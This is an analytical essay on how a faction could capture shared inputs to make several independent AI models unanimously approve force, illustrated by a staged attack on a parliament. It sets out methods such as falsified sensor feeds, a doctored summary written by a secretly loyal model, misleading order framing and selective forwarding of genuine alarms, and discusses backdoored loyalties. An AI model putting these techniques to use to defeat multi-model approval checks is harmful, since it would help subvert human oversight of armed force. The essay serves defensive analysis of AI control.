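# Controlling shared inputs to manufacture agreement among independent AI models

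## What is cross-model agreement meant to prevent, and what does it leave open?

Cross-model agreement is a rule that an action goes ahead only if several separate AI models each approve it. One use is controlling armed force. If a government came to rely on drones and robots for work that soldiers and police officers do now, it could require models from three different developers to agree before those machines use force, so that no one company, and no official with power over one company, could turn them against the state.

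Requiring models to agree guards against corrupt ones, but a faction that cannot corrupt them may still control what they receive. An uncompromised model, one with no backdoor or hidden loyalty, reasons from the sensor feeds, intelligence summaries and orders that reach it. If three such models receive the same false information, all three may approve an action they would reject if they knew the facts. This false agreement looks the same in the log as a real one.

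### Why coups have needed many people

A coup is an illegal seizure of power by a small group. Tom Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, described the two main forms in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* on AXRP. In a military coup, senior officers send units to take key buildings and then announce a new government. In an executive coup, a head of state removes all the checks on their own power. Both forms need many people to cooperate, such as those who guard the parliament or carry out the decrees, and any of them may refuse.

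In mature democracies, soldiers usually refuse to join a coup, or plotters expect them to refuse and never try. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

Davidson told AXRP about the thesis of Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which is that soldiers do not want to fight other soldiers from their own country, so most of them join whichever side they think will win. A coup plotter therefore has to convince everyone that everyone else has already gone along. This is why plotters capture radio stations, and why very small forces have sometimes been enough. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in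 Ghana. Plotters have long tried to control what armed people believe, and cross-model agreement has to cope with the same tactic when the armed party is a machine.

Automation weakens the check because a robot that replaces a soldier also removes the soldier's chance to say no. The robot is loyal to whomever its builders and commanders choose. Davidson said on AXRP that, under current US law, it might be legal to program military robots simply to follow the commander in chief. Forethought's report describes three dangers. Leaders could insist on AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Someone inside an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that the system passes its security tests but later obeys the person it secretly serves. And a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack. The report is about AI that surpasses top human experts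 and robots that fully replace soldiers, neither of which existed when it was written in April 2025.

### What Forethought recommends

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to guard against secret loyalties by procuring AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. Their appendix explains that if several companies supply a country's autonomous weapons and one of them has subverted its products, that company's share should be too small to carry out a coup. They also warn that several arms makers might all build their products with AI from a single project, which could then subvert all of the weapons. So the buyer also has to check where the AI that designs and pilots the weapons comes from.

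This advice is about who makes the machines and doesn't set a voting rule for models. The paper does propose joint approval for large groups of autonomous weapons, but the approvers are several high-ranking human officials, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

Requiring agreement among models goes further than dividing a force among several suppliers. The host of AXRP remarked that it seems important for a plotter that all the AI systems share the same loyalty. Davidson replied that it would be enough for 10% to be secretly loyal if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. If so, dividing a force among four or five suppliers does not help much, because each supplier still holds more than a tenth of it. But if every unit needs approval from all the models, one honest model can hold back the whole force, so the faction has to corrupt every developer.

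The Forethought paper covers inputs only briefly, and its advice to use several providers should not be given more weight than the paper gives it. The paper raises the question of what an AI system should do if it lacks the context to judge whether an action is illegal. It describes how a leader could craft legal and moral justifications aimed at military AI systems, and a note adds that a plotter with a lot of computing power could search for the arguments that work best. It also includes a hypothetical faction that hacks military communications to persuade human officers that a coup has already succeeded. The main text does not discuss the case in which several sound models receive the same false information.

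The warning about a single project behind several arms makers has the same structure, though. Five suppliers that depend on one AI project offer no more protection against subversion than one supplier would, and three models that depend on one feed may likewise offer no more protection against deception than one model.

### The parliament example

Suppose a country's automated security units may enter the parliament building only if three AI models approve. Each model comes from a different developer, and none of the models is compromised. A faction in the interior ministry controls the feed from the operations centre, which gathers reports from across the capital and passes them on. One evening the faction reports an armed attack inside the parliament, when in fact the building is quiet and the members are in session.

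Each model receives the report and a request to send in the units, and each approves. This is the right decision on the evidence they have, because an armed attack on a legislature is about as good a reason as a security force could have for going in, and a model that refused would be a serious liability in a real attack. The units enter, and the faction takes control of the parliament.

No model in this story has to break a rule. Forethought's first recommendation is that AI systems follow the law, and stopping armed attackers is presumably lawful. Forethought also suggests, more speculatively, banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, with an exception for foreign invaders. That would make the faction's work harder, but the faction could then report that the attackers are foreign commandos. Applying such a rule depends on facts that the models learn from the operations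 centre.

Reviewing how the models were used after the event does not solve the problem either. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies log how people use their models and check the logs for signs of misuse. They concede that this mostly helps when a plotter needs many bad responses, and that in the military one bad response might be enough for a catastrophe. The parliament case has the same limitation, because the faction needs each model to be wrong only once.

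### From event to decision

There are seven steps between what happens in the building and what the models decide. The table follows the example through these steps and marks how far a single falsification reaches.

| Step | What happens in the example | What one falsification there reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | Cameras, microphones and door alarms record the building | Every model, if the whole case rests on that sensor; otherwise one item of evidence among several |
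| Collection | The operations centre gathers the feeds and emergency calls over its network | Every model |
| Database | A data platform stores the records and links them to places, people and times | Every model |
| Summary | An analyst or an AI tool condenses the records into a situation report | Every model that receives the report |
| Prompt | Software joins the report to the order and the rules, and puts the question | Every model, if one template serves all three; otherwise one |
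| Model | Each developer's model reasons and answers | One model |
| Vote | A program counts the approvals and releases or holds the units | The outcome itself, whatever the models answered |

The data layer includes everything from the sensor to the prompt. Buying models from three developers adds protection in only one row of the table. A faction that has captured the operations centre can control the shared data before it reaches any of the models, so using thirty models instead of three would add no protection against it.

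The vote is also a single point of failure, since someone who can alter the count can change the result without deceiving any of the models. This is a familiar computer security problem that does not involve the models' judgement.

In real systems, a model may work as an agent and search the database itself instead of waiting for a prepared report. This protects it from a false summary but not from a false database. The summary may also be written by another AI model. Suppose the three voting models are sound, but they all read a situation report written by a fourth model that has a secret loyalty. The faction would then need to corrupt only one developer, which is what the unanimity rule was supposed to rule out.

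Inputs can also be shared without looking alike. One model might receive video, another a written police report, and the third a map of emergency calls. If all of this passes through the operations centre, the centre is a common source, meaning a point upstream of several apparently separate inputs where one falsification changes them all. Someone inspecting the three prompts would see different kinds of evidence that agree, and might find that reassuring.

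### Feed, summary and framing

The faction could create the false agreement in three ways, which require different accomplices and leave the contradicting evidence in different places.

The faction can falsify the sensor feed by replacing the camera pictures with generated or recorded footage of gunmen in the lobby. Nobody further down the path then has to lie, because the analyst accurately summarizes what the cameras show and the database stores that summary unaltered. The faction needs technical access to the cameras or the network, and it has to keep its fakes consistent, because a camera it has overlooked may still show an empty lobby. Once it controls the whole feed, nothing in the records contradicts the story, and anyone checking it would need to hear from people in the building or use a sensor that belongs to someone else.

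*A falsified intelligence summary.* Here the cameras work and show a quiet building, but the report describes an invented attack, or quotes one panicked emergency call and leaves out the forty ordinary ones. Falsifying the report is easier because it takes only one author, or control of the one AI tool that writes reports. A model might notice the mismatch if it can open the genuine footage, which is still in the database, but not if it receives only the report.

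*A false framing of an order.* A framing is the description a model is given of what a situation or an order is. The faction might label the entry an exercise agreed with the speaker of the parliament, a software test with no real units attached, or a protective measure under a state of emergency. The camera footage and every line of the situation report can be accurate, because the falsehood concerns the order's purpose and legal standing, which footage cannot establish. The speaker's office would know whether it had agreed to an exercise, and a court could rule on the emergency measure, but sensors cannot provide either answer. Of the three methods, framing is the closest to something the Forethought paper foresaw, since the crafted justifications it describes would often take this form. The paper suggests that AI systems trained to follow the letter of the law might accept a loophole that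 human soldiers would not take seriously. It also expects systems trained to obey a head of state to be especially inclined to accept that leader's arguments.

The old check on coups was the number of people who had to go along. Using several AI suppliers was meant to restore that check, and all three methods undermine it again. A faction that tries to corrupt three AI companies needs accomplices in all three, while one that falsifies a summary may need only a single duty officer in its own ministry. Probability theory is needed to work out how much the three models' agreement still proves in that situation, and giving them independent inputs is as much an institutional problem as an engineering one.

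### Military platforms and model suppliers in 2026

No public account describes a military letting a panel of models vote on the use of force, but models from several developers already run on a single data platform. The United States is the easiest country to examine because its officials discuss their systems at conferences and with the press.

The Pentagon has been adding AI suppliers since 2025. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that it had picked Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions. The models now reach military users through two main platforms, which work quite differently.

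GenAI.mil is a Pentagon portal for chatting with commercial models, intended for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The portal is cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and the Pentagon describes the military version of ChatGPT as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

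GenAI.mil puts three developers' models behind one login. A model in a chat portal works largely from what the user types or uploads, so the shared login alone does not give the models a shared input. They share one when a staff officer pastes the same situation report into all three and is reassured by their matching answers. According to one official cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the portal had no programming interface and the official could not build agents on it. If that is still so, connecting the portal to live feeds would be hard.

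Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is much closer to the parliament example. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) describes it as a tool that combines separate systems, data streams and intelligence for commanders and greatly speeds up targeting. In the table's terms, Maven covers collection and the database, and probably part of the summary. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, in the Iran conflict. At roughly 340 targets a day, people have little time to go back to the original records behind each one.

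Maven is still spreading. At the conference Harper covered, officials said it was going out to all the commands and to the National Guard Bureau. This matters here because the National Guard is the force US authorities most often call out at home. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened Maven to every command in October. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

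*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. An officer with several systems could at least compare their results. It is hard to judge how much independence the military lost, since the older systems may have drawn on the same sources.

Personnel on Maven, a Pentagon data platform, have used models from at least two current suppliers. The Pentagon first used Anthropic's Claude there to analyse intelligence data, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic then insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the software for all lawful purposes, refused and designated the company a supply-chain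 risk. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier. Vincent reported that Michael also said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either.

In *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, Stan (2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. Sankar has a commercial reason to make the change sound painless. But if his account is even roughly right, the Pentagon can replace the models while keeping the platform that supplies their inputs.

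The Pentagon added suppliers for performance reasons, not as a safeguard against coups. Michael called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model" because a sole supplier might fall behind its competitors. He also said the models have different strengths for different missions, which suggests that users pick one model for a task. Nothing in those remarks suggests that anyone asks several models the same question and waits for them to agree.

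Nobody has disclosed whether ChatGPT and Grok on Maven work from the same records, who writes their prompts, or whether one model's summary becomes another model's input. Nor is it public whether Gemini runs on Maven, or whether anyone compares the models' answers before a strike. Suppliers and deployment methods differ between workspaces and security levels, so what holds on one network may not hold on another. Even the contracts are hard to obtain. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Biddle recounts in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the models on Maven all query the same fused data, in which case one false entry could reach every model, or have separate sources, in which case it might reach only one.

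## How much does agreement prove when every model sees the same evidence?

When several models share one source of evidence, a third approval adds little to the second, and a hundredth adds almost nothing. If a faction controls the source and uses it to fake an attack, even a unanimous vote gives no information about whether the attack is real. The standard argument for consulting several judges assumes that their errors are independent, and errors that come from a shared source are not.

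### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published that argument in 1785. A jury chooses between two answers, one of which is right. Each juror picks the right answer with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. The votes are independent given the truth, so someone who already knows the right answer learns nothing about one juror's vote from seeing another's. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the jury grows.

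If jurors vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority of a three-person jury is right 78% of the time, and the majority of a hundred is almost never wrong. This is because the share of correct votes in a large jury settles near 70%, well above the half that a majority needs.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, applied the theorem to people who put one question to several AI models. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases. At least two advisers still end up on each side about 61% of the time, so some dissent is normal among independent advisers. Sasahara and colleagues suggest that if a panel shows less dissent than independence predicts, after allowing for easy questions and unequal skill, its members' errors are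 probably linked.

That check needs a long series of votes. They also point out that on a single occasion, a panel that is unanimously wrong looks exactly like one that is unanimously right. Independence makes this tolerable, because three independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time are all wrong on only one question in a thousand.

### Shared evidence in Dietrich and List's model

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) examined what information jurors would need to be independent. They would be independent if each viewed the crime scene from a different place and gained a separate item of evidence. In a courtroom, though, all the jurors hear the same witnesses, and the law usually forbids them to use anything they learned elsewhere, so adding jurors does not add evidence. Dietrich and List argue that most real juries and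 many expert panels share their evidence in this way.

Dietrich and List represent the two situations as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. In Condorcet's network, a separate arrow runs from the truth to each vote. In Dietrich and List's network, one arrow runs from the truth to a body of evidence, further arrows run from the evidence to the votes, and no arrow runs directly from the truth to a vote.

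In such a network, anyone who knows the direct causes of something learns nothing more about it from their other effects. For example, flu can cause both a sore throat and a fever. A sore throat makes a fever more likely when nobody has made a diagnosis, but once a doctor knows the patient has flu, the sore throat no longer helps predict the fever. The votes in Condorcet's network are therefore independent given the truth, while those in Dietrich and List's are independent only given the evidence.

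Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit. The observer will conclude that the evidence is badly misleading and will expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. On Condorcet's assumption, the ten wrong votes would have no bearing on the eleventh.

The new network also needs a new definition of competence, since jurors can judge only from the evidence they are shown. Dietrich and List imagine an ideal observer who does not know the truth but interprets any body of evidence as well as anyone could. A juror is competent if they agree with this observer more than half the time. Evidence is misleading when even the ideal observer would draw the wrong conclusion from it. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene and the person has no alibi, so the evidence is misleading even though none of it is false.

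Their theorem is that, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. For any fixed body of evidence, the votes are independent and each has a better than even chance of matching the ideal observer's reading. Condorcet's reasoning therefore applies, and the majority of a large jury almost certainly matches that reading. Since this is true for every possible body of evidence, it is also true on average. Adding jurors therefore corrects mistakes in interpreting the evidence, but a very large jury will still almost certainly be wrong when the evidence is misleading, because the ideal observer would be wrong too.

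Earlier work studied other links between votes, such as jurors who follow an opinion leader. In those models, a larger jury generally still approached certainty, but more slowly, as long as the votes were not too highly correlated. When jurors share the same evidence, a larger jury approaches a limit below certainty.

The jury model fits a panel of AI systems well for two reasons. Jurors can differ in skill, so the result covers AI systems from different developers. Jurors can also miss some of the evidence, because the theorem requires only that whatever each of them uses comes from the same body of evidence. In the parliament example, reports that all come through the operations centre therefore count as one body of evidence, even if they look different.

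Someone who has to act on a verdict needs to know how likely it is to be true. Let r be the probability of guilt before the vote. Let p(1) be the probability that the evidence points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and p(0) the probability that it points to innocence when the defendant is innocent. If every juror votes to convict, the probability of guilt approaches this value as the jury grows:

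1 / (1 + ((1 − r)/r) × ((1 − p(0))/p(1)))

The probability of guilt that a vote can establish stays below 1 whenever innocent people sometimes face incriminating evidence. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely and the evidence misleads one time in ten either way, that probability is at most 90%. A court that requires 95% could then never convict on the vote alone. Dietrich and List note that even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough in such a case.

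### The parliament example in numbers

Suppose each model in the parliament example approves with probability a = 0.95 when its evidence shows an armed attack, and with probability f = 0.02 when it receives clean evidence of a quiet building. A real attack always produces evidence of an attack. On a quiet evening, the feed is false with probability q = 0.01, and a false feed looks just like evidence of a real attack. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and nobody has measured them for a real system.

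If there is no attack, the probability that n models all approve is:

q·aⁿ + (1 − q)·fⁿ

The part containing q covers false feeds, and the part containing 1 − q covers the models' own mistakes on a clean feed. For a single model, they come to 0.95% and 1.98%, or 2.9% together, so most false approvals come from the model's own mistakes. For three models, the total is 0.86%. The models' own mistakes contribute less than 0.001%, so almost all the remaining risk comes from the feed.

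The likelihood ratio measures how strongly approval supports the conclusion that the attack is real. It is the probability of unanimous approval in a real attack divided by its probability when there is no attack. The ratio is 32 for one model and about 100 for three. It equals 1 / (q + (1 − q)·(f/a)ⁿ), and since f/a is small, the last term quickly approaches zero as n grows, leaving 1/q, which is 100 here. This is Dietrich and List's limit for the case where a real attack always shows up in the evidence.

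| Number of models | False approvals, one shared feed | Likelihood ratio, one shared feed | Likelihood ratio, separate feeds | Real attacks approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.9% | 32 | 32 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.94% | 96 | about 1,050 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 99.9 | about 34,000 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.77% | 100 | about 36 million | 77% |

The column for separate feeds assumes that each model has its own feed and that each feed is false 1% of the time, independently of the others. All three models then wrongly approve about once in 40,000 quiet evenings. The models are the same as before, so the whole improvement from 100 to 34,000 comes from separating their feeds.

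With a shared feed, false approvals continue to fall slowly as models are added, but only because a larger panel is more likely to include a model that fails to react to convincing evidence of an attack. That model would also fail to react to a real attack, so the share of real attacks approved falls in the same proportion and the ratio between the two does not improve.

Suppose a commander knows that only one request in a thousand concerns a real attack. Three approvals raise the probability of a real attack to about 9% if the models share a feed, and to 97% if their feeds are separate. To be 95% sure with a shared feed, the commander would need to put the chance of an attack at 16% before consulting any model. A majority rule does not help. If two approvals out of three were enough, the units would respond to 99% of real attacks, but the likelihood ratio would be 89, and with a larger panel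 it would approach the same ceiling.

The ceiling depends on the models reacting to fakes exactly as they do to real attacks. If they could detect even some fakes, they would approve fakes less often, and the ratio could rise above 1/q.

More agreement can also lower confidence. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They assumed that one line-up in a hundred is so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses, then falls to 59% after ten. Witnesses at unbiased line-ups disagree so often that a long run of agreement suggests a biased one. Gunn and colleagues see the same reasoning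 in an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted any defendant whom all the judges condemned.

A faction's fake could also make unanimous approval weaker evidence once the panel grows past a certain size. A faction can make its story as clear as possible, while reports from a real attack are likely to be confused. Suppose models approve 90% of real attacks but 99% of fakes. The likelihood ratio on a shared feed would then peak at 79 with two models and fall to 75 with three and 39 with ten.

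### A faction that always falsifies

So far we have assumed that the feed fails at random on one evening in a hundred, like a faulty camera. But a faction planning a coup falsifies the feed on the evening when it wants the units to enter. On that evening q is 1, and three models approve with probability 0.95³, or 86%.

Three models also approve 86% of real attacks. The likelihood ratio between a real attack and a staged one is therefore 1, and it stays at 1 for any number of models. If the two seemed equally likely before the vote, they are still equally likely after a unanimous approval. Both are very rare in an established democracy, so it would be hard to say which is more likely to explain an alarming report.

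The 14% of attempts that fail offer little protection. They fail because one of the models happens not to react to convincing evidence, and the faction could then send a second, more alarming report. If each report gives the models a fresh chance to react, at least one of two attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The 14% figure also assumes that the models' misjudgements are independent, but Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found that the errors of 28 language models often coincide. If the three models always reacted alike, the first attempt would succeed 95% of the time.

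A good safety record can make this worse. After years without a false alarm, an official might estimate q at one in 10,000 and conclude that a unanimous vote is extremely strong evidence. But the record only measures how often the feed fails by accident, and a faction that plans to exploit the feed once has a strong reason to keep it accurate until then.

Gunn and colleagues also analysed a similar problem in cryptography, testing whether a large number is prime. Each round of a standard test wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so k rounds should wrongly accept it with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. But a single flipped bit in the computer's memory could make the program accept every number. If that fault has probability p_f, the chance of a false acceptance is 4⁻ᵏ(1 − p_f) + p_f. This is the parliament formula with a = 1 and f = ¼, and no number of rounds brings it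 below p_f. Gunn and colleagues estimate that p_f is roughly 2.6 in ten trillion after a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk the designers were aiming for.

When an adversary supplies the number, Gunn and colleagues ask how often the deception will succeed instead of how likely the number is to be prime, because the tester has to assume that it is composite. Cross-model agreement calls for the same change of question. The 0.86% figure is the risk on an ordinary evening with an unreliable feed, and the 86% figure is for when someone is attempting a coup.

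The faction is much less likely to succeed if it controls only some of the feeds. Suppose two models share the captured feed and the third has a clean feed of its own. All three approve only if the third makes a mistake, so the faction succeeds 1.8% of the time. If each model has its own feed and the faction has captured just one, it succeeds about one time in 2,600.

### Common-cause failures in engineering

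Reliability engineers face the same limit when they install backup equipment. Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, give the example of two pressure sensors connected to a single tap. If solids plug the tap, both sensors miss a dangerous rise in pressure, although neither is broken.

The usual way to calculate this risk is the beta-factor model. It divides each item's failure rate into failures of that item alone and failures from a shared cause that disables every item at once. Beta is the shared fraction. Suppose each of three sensors fails one time in a hundred. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a million. If beta is 10%, a shared cause disables all three one time in a thousand, and a fourth sensor would not change that. Rausand reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 puts beta between 1% and 10% for sensors, based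 on a checklist of about 40 questions on matters such as physical separation and whether different staff maintain the equipment.

In the NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) states the general rule that no amount of redundancy can reduce the risk of failure below the risk of a common-cause failure. Common-cause failures typically make up about a tenth of all failures. When they are significant and the overall failure rate is fairly low, Jones finds that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little benefit. The same pattern appears in the parliament table, where adding a third model on a shared feed raises the ratio only from 96 to 99.9.

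In the parliament example, false feeds account for about 32% of a single model's false approvals, so beta is about 32%, well above the standard's range for sensors. The beta-factor model does not fit the example exactly, because it assumes that a shared cause disables everything, whereas an AI model occasionally fails to react to a false feed. It also cannot represent a partly shared arrangement, such as two models on one feed and a third on another, and the parliament calculation showed a large gain from that kind of arrangement.

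For that reason, it is better to show the shared feed in the diagram than to fold it into a percentage. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) lists "common input" as one way a single cause can reach several components. It explains that analysts normally model functional dependencies of this kind explicitly and use factors such as beta for the remaining shared causes. Dietrich and List similarly included the body of evidence in their network.

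Engineers can estimate beta from past failures because failures such as a plugged tap are accidental. Someone planning a coup would choose when to cause a failure, so a beta estimated from accidents would greatly understate the danger.

Ludwig Wittgenstein compared a similar mistake to buying several copies of the same morning newspaper to make sure that its news is true. The remark is in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he discusses checking one memory against another. Someone unsure of a train's departure time might picture the page of the timetable, but if that picture cannot be tested either, it confirms nothing. The comparison fits the shared feed but slightly understates what the models can do. Three models are more like three people reading one newspaper. They can correct each other if one misreads a sentence, but they cannot discover by rereading that the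 reporter made the story up.

### What agreement does reduce

Cross-model agreement greatly reduces the risk from independent model errors. On clean evidence, a single model in the parliament example wrongly approves one request in 50, while three independent models all wrongly approve the same request about once in 125,000. This reduction matters for a system that might receive requests every day, even if nobody ever attempts a coup. In practice, the more often the models make the same mistakes, the smaller the reduction would be.

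Requiring several models to approve also limits what one corrupted model can do. If a single model controls the units and has a secret loyalty, the person it serves can get approval at any time. If two honest models must also approve and their evidence is accurate, that person gets approval only when both make a mistake on the same occasion, which happens once in 2,500 attempts. The corrupted model can still do harm by refusing to approve the defence of the parliament against a real attack, but it cannot send the units in by itself.

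This protection depends on the evidence being accurate. A faction that has captured the shared feed succeeds 86% of the time, and also corrupting one of the models would raise that only to 90%, so the faction would have little reason to risk infiltrating an AI company. With separate feeds, capturing one source would help the faction about as little as corrupting one model, and it would again need accomplices in several places.

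## Can a faction win unanimous approval without falsifying any single fact?

Yes, a faction that chooses which true facts the models see can sometimes do as well as one that invents false ones. The captured feed in the parliament example carried false reports. Suppose instead that every sensor around the building is accurate and the faction only chooses which readings to pass on.

### One alarm out of twenty

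Twenty sensors cover the building, and each sounds a false alarm on 5% of quiet evenings, independently of the others. All twenty stay silent with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. On the other 64% of quiet evenings, at least one sensor sounds an alarm, and the faction can forward that reading and leave out those from the silent sensors. A model that checked the reading's digital signature or the sensor's maintenance record would find nothing wrong, because the reading is authentic.

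How strongly the alarm points to an attack depends on how it reached the model. Suppose each sensor also sounds in 95% of real attacks. A model that assumes the alarm came from one sensor, picked in advance, will treat it as 19 times more likely in an attack than on a quiet evening. If the model's initial estimate of an attack was 10%, it will rise to 68%. But an alarm somewhere among twenty sensors is almost certain in an attack and 64% likely without one. The true ratio is about 1.6, so the estimate should rise only to 15%. The full record would have almost ruled out an attack, since nineteen silent sensors are almost impossible in a real one.

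More sensors make the faction's task easier. With a hundred sensors, three or more give false alarms on 88% of quiet evenings, compared with 7.5% with twenty. The faction could then give each of three models a different alarm, and anyone comparing the prompts would see three separate sensors in agreement.

Economists call this selective disclosure. In the standard setting, which *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) also uses, a sender can conceal evidence but cannot falsify it. A good defence for the receiver is to treat silence as the worst possible news, because a sender with anything better to report then gains by reporting it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which studies company managers and investors, finds that this outcome can survive even when disclosure is costly. It fails only if disclosure costs some managers so much that they would rather let investors assume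 the worst.

A model could apply the same defence by assuming that every sensor missing from its report detected nothing. To do so, it needs the total number of sensors, twenty, and the faction may control that information too. The defence could also fail in a real attack. If the attackers cut the cables, the model would treat the dead sensors as having detected nothing and refuse to protect the building.

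Passing on the full record may not be enough either. In a pilot with two detective-style stories, *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) found that models tended to pick out striking, suspicious information and overlook less noticeable evidence that cleared someone. Two stories are too few to establish a general weakness, but models might overlook nineteen silent sensors in the same way.

### The prosecutor and the judge

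Even a model that knows about the selection and reasons perfectly from it can approve too often. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must by law report the full outcome of the investigation, but chooses what to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run.

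The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of every 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60 of the 100, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

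The judge decides 70 of the hundred cases correctly, but would do just as well by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let p be the probability of a real attack before any report, and let t be the threshold, meaning how probable an attack must be before a model approves. Among the cases a model approves, the share of real attacks must be at least t, or a model that reasons correctly would not have approved them. Real attacks make up only p of all cases. If A is the share of cases approved, then t × A cannot exceed p, so:

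A ≤ p / t

For the prosecutor this gives 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. If the judge required 90% certainty, the limit would be 33%. The sender reaches the limit by having every real case produce the alarming result, along with just enough of the other cases to bring the receiver's certainty down to the threshold.

Someone worried about a coup cares most about approvals on quiet evenings. A sender can win approval on at most a fraction p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)) of those evenings.

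| Chance of an attack before the report | Certainty the model requires | Most cases approved, overall | Most quiet evenings approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.11% | 0.011% |

A strict and well-informed model is hard to persuade in calm times. On an ordinary evening, the faction would succeed about once in 9,000 attempts. But the faction can wait for a bombing or a week of riots, after which a sensible model would start from a much higher probability of attack.

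In the parliament example, the prosecutor's choice of investigation corresponds to standing decisions by the operations centre, such as where the cameras point and what triggers a report. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender fixes these choices in advance and then reports truthfully. They also show that letting the sender withhold results changes nothing, provided that the reported results are verifiable and the receiver knows which investigation took place. A faction planning a single coup can hardly bind itself to a reporting rule, but the limit still applies, because they prove that a sender gains at least as much with this commitment as in any other form of communication with a rational receiver.

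### What a second and third model add

If all the models see one public signal, start from the same prior and reason correctly, they reach the same probability of an attack. Models with the same threshold will then all approve or all refuse, so the limit is the same for a hundred models as for one.

When thresholds differ, the strictest one sets the limit. Suppose three models require 50%, 70% and 90% certainty. With a prior of 30%, the faction can win unanimous approval in at most 33% of cases, the same as if it faced the third model alone. Raising the third model's threshold to 95% would lower the limit to 32%. However, reports from a real attack may be too confused to meet a strict threshold.

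Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, modeled a sender who needs every vote. A voter gains 1 if the group approves a good project and loses an amount that varies by voter if it approves a bad one. A voter who would lose 9 needs to be at least 90% sure the project is good. When all the voters care about the same fact, the sender's best policy is to always recommend approval for a good project, and to recommend it for a bad one just often enough that the strictest voter is indifferent between approving and rejecting, so the more lenient voters approve too.

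In this setting, the outcome is the same whether voters receive their evidence publicly or privately, and whether they vote at once or in turn, so changing either is no safeguard. Under unanimity, one voter's approval counts only if all the others approve, so each voter reasons as if the others had approved. Bardhi and Guo also show that adding voters never helps the sender, so a larger panel is at worst useless against this kind of persuasion.

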